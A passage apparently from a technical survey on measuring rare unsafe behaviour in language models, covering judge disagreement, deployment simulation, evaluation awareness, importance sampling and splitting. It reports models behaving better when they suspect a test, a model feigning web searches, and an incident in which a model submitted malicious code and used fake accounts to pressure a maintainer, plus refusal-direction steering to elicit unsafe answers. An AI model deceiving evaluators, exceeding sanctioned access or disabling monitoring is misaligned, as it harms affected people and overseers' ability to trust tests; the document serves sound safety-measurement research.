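StrongREJECT grades refusal as 0 or 1, and convincingness and specificity from 1 to 5. Broadwater and Broadwater count any score above zero as a failure, so an answer graded 2 for convincingness and 1 for specificity counts. They also judged the same answers with a second rule, which asked whether an answer was harmful or failed to turn down a harmful task. For each rule, they took the requests that had produced no failure in five answers and counted how many of them produced a failure in the next 20. Removing a safety instruction doubled the count under StrongREJECT, from 8 to 16, and raised it about tenfold under the second rule, from 2 to 21.

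With the safety instruction in place, the two rules agreed on 98.8% of answers, but two judges that each flagged 1% of answers at random would agree 98% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.387.

### When people disagree

Some apparent judge errors are disagreements about the rule. Dobi and colleagues report that their judge's false positives are rarely harmless content, and that most are borderline under the policy. Pinterest's experts decide these cases against the written policy and use them to improve the judge's instructions. Researchers also draw the line in different places. Labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted instructions as harmful if the model had gone along with the request, even when the instructions would not work. Labellers concerned only with usable information would have counted fewer answers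 as harmful.

Disagreement among experts about which outputs are unsafe changes the rate of common failures only a little, but it can determine the rate of rare ones. Suppose a million outputs contain 10 that every expert would call unsafe and 100 that experts disagree about. The failure rate is anywhere from 10 to 110 per million, and a larger test won't narrow that range. The share of borderline cases probably grows as models improve, since obvious failures are easier to notice and train away.

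Most correction methods avoid this problem by assuming that each output has one true label. Feng and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the label as uncertain. Until then, a tester can report both the rate of clear failures and the rate that includes borderline ones.

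## Whether test inputs resemble real use

Even with a perfect judge and an unlimited budget, a tester would learn the failure rate only for the inputs in the test. Whether that rate holds in real use depends on how the tester chose the inputs.

### Finding failures and estimating their frequency

Zhao distinguishes debug testing from acceptance testing. Debug testing is meant to find failures so that developers can fix the faults behind them, and it deliberately favours hard or suspicious cases. Acceptance testing runs the system as if people were already using it, to check whether the evidence supports a claim about how often it will fail. Zhao compares debug testing to driving lessons, where the instructor makes a learner repeat difficult manoeuvres, and acceptance testing to the driving test, which is meant to resemble ordinary driving. The share of manoeuvres a learner gets wrong in lessons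 would be a poor estimate of their accident rate.

Red-teaming is debug testing. Suppose red-teamers assemble a set of adversarial prompts and a model answers 5% of them unsafely. Let $w$ be the share of real requests that resemble the set, and $r$ the failure rate on all other requests. The failure rate in use is

$$p = 0.05\,w + r\,(1-w)$$

and the test measures neither $w$ nor $r$. Guessing $w$ and taking $r$ to be zero, as in the example with Anthropic's harmful prompts, can give a rate that is far too low. If $r$ is 1 in 1,000, the rate is at least 1 in 1,000 whatever $w$ is. Even the 5% is soft, because the set counts every prompt equally, while in real use one of them may be a thousand times as common as another.

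OpenAI has published both kinds of figure for GPT-5.4. The table compares the model's results on OpenAI's difficult prompts with the rates that Williams and colleagues measured in use after release.

| Category | Unsafe replies to difficult prompts | Unsafe replies in use, per 100,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
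| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | – |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | – |

No single factor converts failure rates on test prompts into failure rates in real use. GPT-5.4 failed 2.5 times as often on the violence prompts as on the sexual ones, but in real use its violence failures were one-eighth as common as its sexual ones.

OpenAI builds its set of difficult prompts from earlier models' failures, so a new model that fails on different requests can look safe. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of extremist content in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies, but neither model gave an unsafe reply to the difficult prompts.

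Tests whose inputs don't resemble real use are still worth running. A random sample of 10,000 ordinary replies from GPT-5.4 would contain, on average, less than one extremism failure, so a developer who wants examples to study has to search for them deliberately.

Researchers can also invent a distribution of prompts and measure the failure rate on that. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) turn random numbers into strings of tokens, send these to a model and estimate how often it produces extremely long or repetitive replies. This probability is well defined, and anyone can reproduce the distribution and compare models on it. But the estimates varied substantially when the researchers changed the distribution, and they warn against treating the estimates as rates in real use.

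### Simulating a release

Deployment simulation, the method that Williams and colleagues describe, takes its inputs from real conversations with the previous model. It has five steps.

1. OpenAI draws user messages at random from recent traffic and keeps each conversation up to that message.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in a setting that imitates the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
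4. OpenAI adds any new kinds to its list, fixes a grading prompt for each one and takes the share of flagged replies as its forecast.
5. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real replies. It checks whether it missed a kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate moved in the forecast direction and how close the forecast was.

Freezing the graders stops anyone from adjusting them until the forecast looks right. It also means that the same imperfect grader scores both the forecast and the outcome, so a grader that wrongly flags 50 safe replies per 100,000 adds about 50 per 100,000 to both rates. A close match therefore shows that the method can predict the rate of flagged replies, which may differ from the true rate of unsafe ones.

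The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models released between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The 20 categories include forbidden content, such as harassment, and deception, such as claiming to have finished work the model had not done. Williams and colleagues analyzed the earlier releases retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered their forecasts before looking at the outcome data, but they improved the simulation after the model's release and filed new forecasts then.

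### How good the forecasts were

The simulation was best at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. In the 13 cases where forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the difficult prompts. Thirteen cases are few, but the simulation was right in all 7 of those cases and in five others. Three of those five were in extremism, where no model gave an unsafe reply to the difficult prompts, so the prompts could not show a change.

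The 92% figure covers only changes that actually happened, but before release a developer has only the forecast. According to the published rates for forbidden content, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 cases, and the rate moved in the forecast direction in 10 of them. In one case, the simulation forecast that the rate of self-harm failures would fall more than fivefold, but it fell by only about 10%.

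Across 60 combinations of category and model, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 10 counts the same as one from 10 to 100. The actual rates ranged from below 1 to above 300 per 100,000, so a forecast could be several times too high or too low without lowering the correlation much. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

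For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were no better on average than assuming that the new model would fail as often as the last one (p = 0.66). The simulation came closer in 11 of 20 categories. These included 8 of the 11 categories in which the failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of the 9 in which it changed less. A developer who wants to know roughly how often a familiar failure occurs could therefore use the previous model's rate instead of running the simulation. But that rate can't be used to predict a change, and it doesn't exist for a new kind of failure.

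### A twentyfold error

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall sixfold, from GPT-5.2's 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies to 1.7, but the real rate tripled to 35.2.

A simulation can differ from real use in its conversations and in the software and tools around the model. Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, so that any remaining gap would come from the software and tools. Most of the gap remained for the largest errors. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated its replies through a different system from the one ChatGPT uses, which they have since corrected. Misuse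 of a tool would plausibly be especially sensitive to how the tool is set up.

The lowest rate at which the audit can reliably detect a new kind of misbehaviour is about 0.003%, or 1 reply in 35,000. Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000 conversations. They allowed for up to ten new behaviours, so to keep the total chance of missing any of them at 5%, the chance of missing each one has to be at most 0.5%. A behaviour that appears 20 times on average has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, and 20 in 700,000 is 1 in 35,000.

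At ChatGPT's reported 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour just under that floor could occur 70,000 times a day. The floor is seven times higher than the rule of three would give for a sample of this size, because that rule assumes that a judge can recognise a single failure, whereas an audit has to detect a behaviour that no judge yet checks for. The audit's sensitivity has so far been tested only on calculator hacking, a fairly common behaviour, which it would have caught before the release of GPT-5.1.

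### Later system cards

OpenAI has used the method since, though not consistently. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) called the method experimental and estimated that 56 in 100,000 of the model's replies would break the harassment policy. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) put the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, at 8.6 in 100,000. Most of this sixfold drop must come from changes in the method and the categories, because OpenAI found no significant change in harassment when it ran both models through the same simulation.

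The July card contains only part of the fifth step. OpenAI had changed its simulation too much to fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened. Instead, it ran GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations and compared the result with real traffic. The typical error was a factor of 1.2. This tests the software but not the harder part of the forecast, which is how a new model will behave with future users.

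OpenAI's August update to GPT-5.6 lists only difficult prompts under forbidden content. In September, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 tasks simulating its own employees' coding work. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats this as evidence about its internal use of the model, because customers' tasks differ from its employees'.

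### When the model suspects a test

A test with realistic requests can still mislead if the model recognises it as a test and changes its behaviour. This is called evaluation awareness. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The main clues were formats such as exam questions. In tests of misbehaviour, the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. Simulated conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of real ones on every measure, which may be the clearest advantage of simulation.

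The effect on a measured rate depends on how often the model suspects a test. Suppose it never misbehaves when it does, and otherwise fails at rate $u$. If it suspects a test in a share $a$ of the runs, the measured rate is

$$m = (1-a)\,u$$

If a model behaves safely whenever it suspects a test, its failure rate in real use, where suspicion is rare, will be close to $u = m/(1-a)$, where $m$ is the measured rate and $a$ is the share of tests it suspects. The true rate is twice the measured rate if the model suspects half of the tests, ten times if it suspects 90%, and a hundred times if it suspects 99%. If it recognises every test, a measured rate of zero is compatible with any true rate. The error is larger still if the model is most likely to suspect the tests that would otherwise be most likely to cause it to fail.

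Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, faced this problem with GPT-6 Astra. In one of its tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of runs at the highest effort setting. If Astra recognised only those runs as tests, the formula would raise its rate from 0.17% to 0.34%, still about a hundredth of Sol's. But if Astra recognised 99.5% of the tests and usually left this out of its reasoning, the corrected rate would be 34%, about the same as Sol's. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

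A model may suspect that it is being tested without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) separates what a model represents internally about being tested from what it writes, and reports that all the models in the study internally distinguished tests from real use. OpenAI also found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol can. Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test therefore doesn't rule out suspicion in the remaining runs.

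These figures show that models recognise tests, but they are weaker evidence that recognition changes what models do. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how hard this effect is to establish. AISI was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 of 43 runs in which the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No real harm followed.

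Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation. If that belief caused the attacks, the test would have overstated the danger, because a model may behave worse when it thinks nothing is real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the scenario in simulated copies. The model gave invalid reasons for thinking the people were simulated, and it frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to count such attacks as important evidence of misbehaviour even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

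A practical reason to agree with them is that a model can be wrong when it believes it is in a test. Anthropic found four other incidents in which testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

Newer models behaved better in the same scenario. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this reflects better training or greater awareness of being tested. Both explanations fit the measured rate, but they predict very different behaviour in real use.

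More realistic tests help to distinguish models that behave well in general from models that behave well only in tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly and colleagues (2026) built a test environment whose transcripts none of the models they tested could reliably distinguish from real ones. Such a test would expose a model that behaves well only when it is confident of being tested, but not one that misbehaves only when it is confident of not being tested, because that model would behave well whenever it was unsure.

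### What past conversations leave out

Even tests that a model can't distinguish from real use represent only the use they were drawn from. Williams and colleagues left out the conversations of people who don't share their data, as well as temporary chats and traffic from outside software that connects to the models. Someone planning a crime has more reason than most people to prefer those channels, so the sample probably contains too few dangerous requests.

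For ordinary conversation, differences between users seem to have only a modest effect on forecasts. Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic, and the old chats still predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time. Outside researchers can therefore make rough forecasts without access to OpenAI's traffic. The rates also drift while the model stays the same. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week while one model was in service than it changed from that model to the next, though OpenAI's adjustments to its standing instructions may account for some of this variation.

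New tools are harder to test. If a model gains the ability to make payments, no earlier conversation contains a request to pay someone, so resampling old conversations cannot show how the model handles such requests.

Small differences in the instructions can also change the failure rate greatly. AISI placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the stated rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules more explicitly ruled out internet use. Nobody knows how many customers use either wording.

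Long agent tasks are harder to test realistically because an agent acts on files, websites and other systems that change as it works. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to simulate the systems' responses. At first, a judge model mistook the simulated runs for real ones only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the simulator the original transcript, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For the Astra simulation it was 42.6%. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6% of those runs, against 0.76% in the original traffic, so the model may have noticed flaws in the simulation.

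The simulation also replaces only the last part of a task. An earlier model did everything before that, and it may have avoided trouble that the new model would have got into at the start. The break-in at Hugging Face grew out of weeks of messages among more than a thousand agents, and samples of separate conversations don't include interactions like that.

### When users adapt

All these forecasts assume that people will send the new model the same kinds of requests they sent the old one, but people tend to give a better model harder tasks. Suppose a model fails on 1 in 10,000 easy tasks and 1 in 1,000 hard ones, and 1% of its tasks are hard. Its overall failure rate is about 1.1 in 10,000. The next model's failure rates are half as high on both kinds of task, and a simulation on old conversations correctly forecasts that the overall rate will halve if the mix of tasks stays the same. But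 if half of the tasks users give the new model are hard, its overall rate will be about 2.8 in 10,000, two and a half times the old model's, even though the new model is safer on both easy and hard tasks.

Attackers adapt to a new model more deliberately than other users do. Suppose 1,000 people a day make a dangerous request that the old model always granted on the first try. The new model grants it 1 time in 100, so a simulation that replays old conversations forecasts 10 unsafe answers a day. But those conversations contain no retries, because nobody needed to retry. If each person now asks up to 20 times and stops after succeeding, about 182 will get an answer. The rate per request is still 1%, as forecast, but the number of unsafe answers is about 18 times higher. The number could also be lower than forecast if most people give up or move to another company's model.

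Zhao's main argument is that a failure rate in use depends on the users as well as the model. For ordinary use, a developer can publish a separate rate for each kind of task, so anyone can recalculate the total when the mix of tasks changes. This doesn't work for attackers, because they look for the requests most likely to cause a failure within each kind. A more useful figure for them is how often they succeed within a set number of attempts, which the developer has to measure again as they improve. Zhao also recommends that developers state in advance which changes in the service, its users or its measurement would require a new assessment.

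## Provoking rare failures and correcting for it

When a model fails once in 10,000 answers, naive sampling produces almost entirely safe ones. A tester can instead make failures more common and still estimate their true rate, provided the tester knows how much more likely each failure has become and divides by that factor. Importance sampling draws answers from an altered version of the model. Splitting leaves the model unchanged, copies the attempts that come closest to failing, and counts each copy as a fraction of an attempt.

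Researchers tried both techniques on other neural networks before applying them to language models. Uesato and colleagues (2018) trained a predictor of failure and used it to choose test situations for simulated robots and racing cars. Webb and colleagues (2019) used splitting to estimate how often small random changes to an input would make a network misclassify it.

### Importance sampling

Fix one request, and let $P(y)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to it. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if the answer is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The elicitation probability is the total probability of the unsafe answers:

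$$p = \sum_y P(y)\,h(y)$$

Now take another distribution over answers, $Q$, which gives unsafe ones more often. This is the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by $Q(y)$ leaves the sum unchanged:

$$p = \sum_y Q(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,h(y)$$

The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from $Q$, so a tester can draw $n$ answers from the proposal and calculate

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

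The ratio $P(y)/Q(y)$ is the answer's weight. If $Q$ makes an unsafe answer 1,000 times more likely than $P$ does, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it averages out to $p$ over many repetitions, as long as $Q$ gives some probability to every unsafe answer the model could give. If $Q$ never produces a certain unsafe answer, the estimate misses that answer's share of $p$, no matter how many answers are drawn.

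Suppose the true failure rate is $10^{-4}$ and the proposal makes every unsafe answer exactly 1,000 times more likely, so it fails 10% of the time. In 1,000 draws the tester sees about 100 failures, each with a weight of 0.001, and the estimate is 100 × 0.001 / 1,000, or $10^{-4}$. The relative error is about 9.5%. Naive sampling would need about 1.1 million answers for the same relative error.

The ideal proposal gives only unsafe answers, in the same proportions as the model does:

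$$Q^*(y) = \frac{P(y)\,h(y)}{p}$$

Every draw then has a weight of exactly $p$, so a single draw gives the answer with no error. The tester can't build this proposal, because its formula contains $p$, the number they are trying to find. But it shows that a good proposal should fail often and in the same ways as the original model.

A proposal that fails often in the wrong ways is dangerous. For example, a model might give unsafe instructions inside a story nine times as often as it gives them directly, while the proposal almost always gives them directly.

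| Kind of failure | Probability under the model | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instructions | $10^{-5}$ | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Instructions inside a story | $9 \times 10^{-5}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 90 |

In 1,000 draws, the chance of seeing even one story is 0.1%. The tester will almost certainly see about 100 direct failures and report a rate of $10^{-5}$ with a relative error of 9.5%. That is a tenth of the true rate, with a narrow interval around it. If a story does appear, its weight of 90 pushes the estimate to 9%, which is 900 times the true rate. The estimates average $10^{-4}$ over many runs, so the method is unbiased, but practically every individual run gives an estimate far from the true rate.

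Because of this lopsidedness, the tester gets a firm guarantee in only one direction. By Markov's inequality, an unbiased estimate that can't be negative will exceed 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time. An estimate of $10^{-4}$ therefore gives 95% confidence that the true rate is at least $5 \times 10^{-6}$. Before release, a developer needs to know how far the true rate could be above the estimate, but no equally general bound exists for that.

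### Steering a model towards unsafe answers

For language models, $P(y)$ is easy to compute, since it is the product of the token probabilities. The hard part is the proposal. Angell and colleagues build theirs from the model itself. They run the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, average its activations (the numbers it computes internally) over each set and take the difference, which gives a direction associated with refusing. They then remove part of that direction while the model writes:

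$$\tilde h = h - \lambda\, r\, r^{\top} h$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one point in the network, $r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much of that direction to remove, from none at 0 to all at 1. This technique, called activation steering, requires no training.

Stronger steering gives more unsafe answers, but they resemble the original model's unsafe answers less. The mismatch builds up quickly because an answer's weight is a product of one ratio per token. If the steered model makes every token of one 200-token answer 5% more likely and every token of another 5% less likely, their weights differ by a factor of about 500 million, and a few answers will dominate any average.

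Angell and colleagues use two steps to keep the weights under control. In mixing, the software picks each token from a blend of the steered and original models' probabilities, with a share $\alpha$ for the original. The proposal can then produce any text that the original model can. The guarantee on the weights is weak, though, because the maximum weight grows with each token. With $\alpha$ at one half, an answer's weight could still reach about a million after 20 tokens. In switching, the steered model writes only the first few tokens and the original model writes the rest. After the switch, the two probabilities are identical and cancel out of the weight. In the 200-token example, switching after 20 tokens would cut the gap between the two weights from 500 million to about 7. This presumably loses little, because a model's opening words usually determine whether it refuses.

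That leaves three settings to choose: the steering strength, the share $\alpha$ and the switching point. Angell and colleagues choose them with the cross-entropy method, a standard technique from rare-event simulation. They draw answers under random settings, keep the unsafe ones and weight each by $P/Q$ so that they represent the original model's failures. They then pick the settings that make these weighted failures most probable, which brings the proposal as close to the ideal one as the available settings allow. They use a tenth of the requests for this step and apply the chosen settings to all of them.

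Angell and colleagues tested the method on the 313 harmful requests they had already sampled 10,000 times each. Its estimates from 1,000 samples per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and that it can estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$ from 500 samples. At that rate, a tester who collected 500 ordinary answers would have a 95% chance of seeing no failure. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, which they provoked with leading questions such as one about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, an animal that doesn't exist. The advantage was larger for rarer behaviours.

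The check against naive sampling is weakest for very rare failures, where the method would be most useful. Ten failures in 10,000 ordinary answers give a 95% interval from $4.8 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1.8 \times 10^{-3}$, so the reference rate is uncertain by a factor of almost four. The comparison of individual requests also leaves out every request with no failure in 10,000 ordinary answers, which is 26% of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 was $5 \times 10^{-12}$. At that rate, naive sampling would take about 200 billion answers to see a single failure, and the true rate could be far higher if the proposal missed the main way Phi-4 fails.

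The judge's mistakes can also distort the estimate. Suppose we grade the 1,000 answers from the good proposal above with the judge from the earlier example, which catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1 safe answer in 1,000. It flags about 90 of the 100 failures and about one of the 900 safe answers. Each failure has a weight of 0.001, but the safe answer has a weight of about 1.1, because the proposal gives safe answers slightly less often than the model does. That one mistake raises the estimate from $0.9 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1.2 \times 10^{-3}$. Importance sampling doesn't reduce the judge's bias, but it makes the bias much easier to remove, because people would have to read only 91 flagged answers here, compared with about 1,090 to find the same 90 failures by naive sampling.

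### What a harmless rewording does

Estimating the elicitation probability with little compute made it practical for Angell and colleagues to test how much it depends on the wording of a request. They had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. Rewording often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude.

When asked for "the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes", Phi-4 had an estimated probability of $9.3 \times 10^{-7}$ of answering harmfully. When asked how xenophobic beliefs "can be most potently spread", the probability was 0.19, about 200,000 times higher. For Llama-3.1-8B, the worst rewording of the same request raised the probability from $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ to 0.28. These are the worst of 25 rewordings, so the typical change is smaller. But ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest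 estimates produced harmful answers quickly.

An average over wordings depends almost entirely on the worst one. If users chose among Phi-4's 25 rewordings equally often, the worst one, with a failure rate of 0.19, would bring the overall rate to at least 0.19/25, or about 0.8%, thousands of times the rate for the original. A precise failure probability for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model handles the request in use, where people phrase it differently. With enough requests and wordings, a tester can begin to forecast the risk for unseen requests, as Angell and colleagues also tried to do.

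### Learning which requests fail

Importance sampling can also work on the requests instead of the answers. Kim and colleagues did this with their arithmetic word problems, in which most of a model's errors came from a few inputs. Each problem is a template with slots for names and numbers, and ordinary testing fills every slot at random. Their version of the cross-entropy method learns better odds for each slot:

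1. Draw a batch of problems from the current odds, which start out equal.
2. Keep the problems that the model gets wrong, and weight each by $P/Q$, its probability under equal odds divided by its probability under the current ones.
3. Move the odds for each slot a tenth of the way towards the values that appear in the weighted errors.
4. Repeat ten times.

The resulting distribution repeatedly chooses the fraction 2/7, for example, if the model often gets it wrong. To cover errors on other problems, Kim and colleagues mix the original distribution back in with a share of 10, 30 or 50%. Because they mix whole problems rather than single tokens, a 10% share limits each problem's weight to at most 10.

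The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, where 81% of the model's errors involved wrongly multiplying a single value, 35. Most savings were much smaller. For gpt-oss-20b they ranged from 1.3-fold to 6.8-fold, and on several templates the method saved almost nothing. The 156-fold saving also depends on taking a majority vote over 16 answers, which removes scattered errors. With a vote over four answers, the saving for the same model and template was only 1.06-fold.

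All these figures are somewhat optimistic. Kim and colleagues tried several ways of dividing the budget between learning the odds and measuring the rate, and report the best results. A tester would have to guess the right division in advance. They also left out templates on which a model made too few errors to measure, which are the cases where a developer would most want help.

This method is hard to apply to safety because the weights require $P(x)$, the probability of each request in ordinary use. For problems generated from a template, $P(x)$ is one divided by the number of possible problems. For a chatbot, nobody knows the probability that a user will type a given message. A developer can sample messages from real traffic, but can't compute the weights needed to correct for sampling from another source.

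Steering the model's answers doesn't solve this problem, because the tester still has to draw the requests in the ordinary way. If every request has a small chance of making a model fail, importance sampling over answers could measure its failure rate from a handful of requests. But it doesn't help with a model like B in the earlier example, which always fails on a few rare requests and never on the rest.

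### A check against a billion responses

A proposal may fail in unrepresentative ways, but this is hard to check because genuine rare failures are hard to collect. For *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) collected them from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model small enough to run with little compute. They generated a billion short responses, 50 million to each of 20 user messages. A simple text rule then marked which responses contained profanity, mentioned goblins, switched to Chinese characters or showed one of four other quirks. The researchers turned 21 pairs of message and behaviour into tasks, with the behaviour's probability ranging from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. For each task they know the true rate and have genuine examples to compare with a proposal's output.

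They compared several ways of building a proposal. Some need little compute, such as instructing the model to misbehave, picking the best of many such instructions written by another model, or steering activations as Angell and colleagues do. Others train a copy of the model, which takes more compute. Each proposal had to produce the behaviour at least 10% of the time.

Their measure of faithfulness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For every genuine example, take the logarithm of how many times more probable it is among the model's own failures than among the proposal's, and average the result. A divergence of zero means that the two sets of failures match. It also determines roughly how many draws importance sampling needs:

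$$n \approx \frac{e^{\text{KL}}}{Q(\text{failure})}$$

A divergence of 2 multiplies the draws by 7, and a divergence of 10 by 22,000.

No method both used little compute and closely matched the true failures. The methods that used little compute stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model and stayed far from the true failures. In one task, the user asked what "get sandbagged" means and the target behaviour was swearing, which the model does about 56 times in a million. The best selected instruction had a divergence of 25. By the formula, an accurate estimate would take about 80 billion draws, whereas naive sampling gets within 10% with about 2 million. The steered model's answer was also a string of garbled syllables, while genuine profane answers were ordinary definitions with a swear word in them.

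Training a copy of the model on genuine failures came closer, but it overtook the methods that use less compute only after about a million runs, which is too many to be useful for estimating a rate. With about 4 million runs, the most tested, the trained proposals were still off by a factor of about four on average. Three million of those runs were used to find failures to train on. Even for the rarest behaviours, three million runs would contain about 30 failures, and simply counting them gives the rate to within about 18%.

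Xun and colleagues estimated the rate with 960 draws from each of 4,968 proposals that had passed the 10% requirement. For the 28% of proposals whose divergence was low enough for 960 draws to suffice, the typical estimate was about 7% too low. The other proposals mostly gave underestimates too, and these were larger the further the proposal was from the true failures. The two best low-compute methods were typically wrong by a factor of 20 to 90. These results show the same problem as the story example above, across thousands of proposals and in a setting where the true rate was known.

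How far this counts against Angell and colleagues is debatable. Their steering removes a refusal direction that earlier work had already identified, and there may be no equally convenient direction for mentioning goblins. In *PosteriorBench*, steering reached the 10% requirement in every run for 12 tasks and in no run for the other nine, and its success depended more on the behaviour than on how rare the behaviour was. Also, whenever Xun and colleagues added Angell and colleagues' mixing and switching steps to a proposal, it moved closer to the true failures.

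But every method did worse on two behaviours that need a judge, one of which was encouraging the user to commit suicide, than on the short tasks, even though both behaviours were more common than 1 in 10,000. The responses in these tests ran to 2,048 tokens. The divergence adds up over tokens, so long answers and long agent tasks should be even harder.

A tester can't measure the divergence without a set of real failures, but can build several proposals and compare their estimates. Because poor proposals usually underestimate the failure rate, a large disagreement suggests that the lower estimates are wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, because all the proposals may miss the same failures.

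### Splitting

Splitting breaks one rare event into a chain of common ones. Suppose an unsafe answer can arise only by passing five milestones, each of which 1 in 10 of the attempts that reached the previous one will pass. Then

$$p = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_5 \mid F_4) = 0.1^5 = 10^{-5}$$

The tester runs 1,000 attempts and finds that about 100 pass the first milestone. From those 100 the tester starts 1,000 new attempts, of which about 100 pass the second milestone, and so on. Each step measures a probability of 1 in 10, which takes few samples. For $N$ independent samples, the squared relative error of one step is $0.9/(0.1N)$, and these add up over the steps:

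$$\sqrt{5 \times \frac{0.9}{0.1 \times 1000}} \approx 0.21$$

The 5,000 attempts estimate the rate with a relative error of about 21%. Naive sampling would need over 2 million attempts to match that. The gap widens as failures get rarer, because each tenfold drop in the rate multiplies the attempts naive sampling needs by ten but adds only one step to splitting. At a rate of $10^{-9}$, splitting would reach an error of 28% with nine steps and 9,000 attempts, while naive sampling would need about 12 billion attempts.

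These ideal figures assume that the 1,000 attempts in each step are independent, but the attempts descend from about 100 survivors and resemble one another. The figures also assume that someone can tell which attempts have passed a milestone.

### Splitting inside an answer

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to an answer as the model writes it. The method comes from simulations of how proteins bind. It might start 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000. At regular checkpoints, it groups the partial answers by how likely they seem to lead to a failure. It then gives every group about the same number of continuations by copying partial answers in the small groups and dropping some in the large ones. Each group's total weight stays the same and is shared equally among its members. The estimated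 failure rate is the total weight of the unsafe answers.

Suppose at the first checkpoint 990 of the 1,000 answers have begun to refuse and 10 have begun to comply, so the groups have weights of 0.99 and 0.01. The tester then generates 500 continuations from each group, so each complying continuation has a weight of 0.01 / 500, or 0.00002. If 5% of the complying continuations end up unsafe, the tester sees about 25 failures and estimates a failure rate of 25 × 0.00002, or 1 in 2,000. An ordinary sample of 1,000 answers would contain 0.5 failures on average.

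All the text comes from the original model, so no proposal can drift away from it. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups. But whether the method beats naive sampling depends on the grouping, as their test on a small story-writing model shows. About 1.2 in 100,000 of the model's stories were toxic, and each run had a budget of 14,336 stories. The table gives the method's efficiency relative to naive sampling, where a figure below 1 means naive sampling would have been better.

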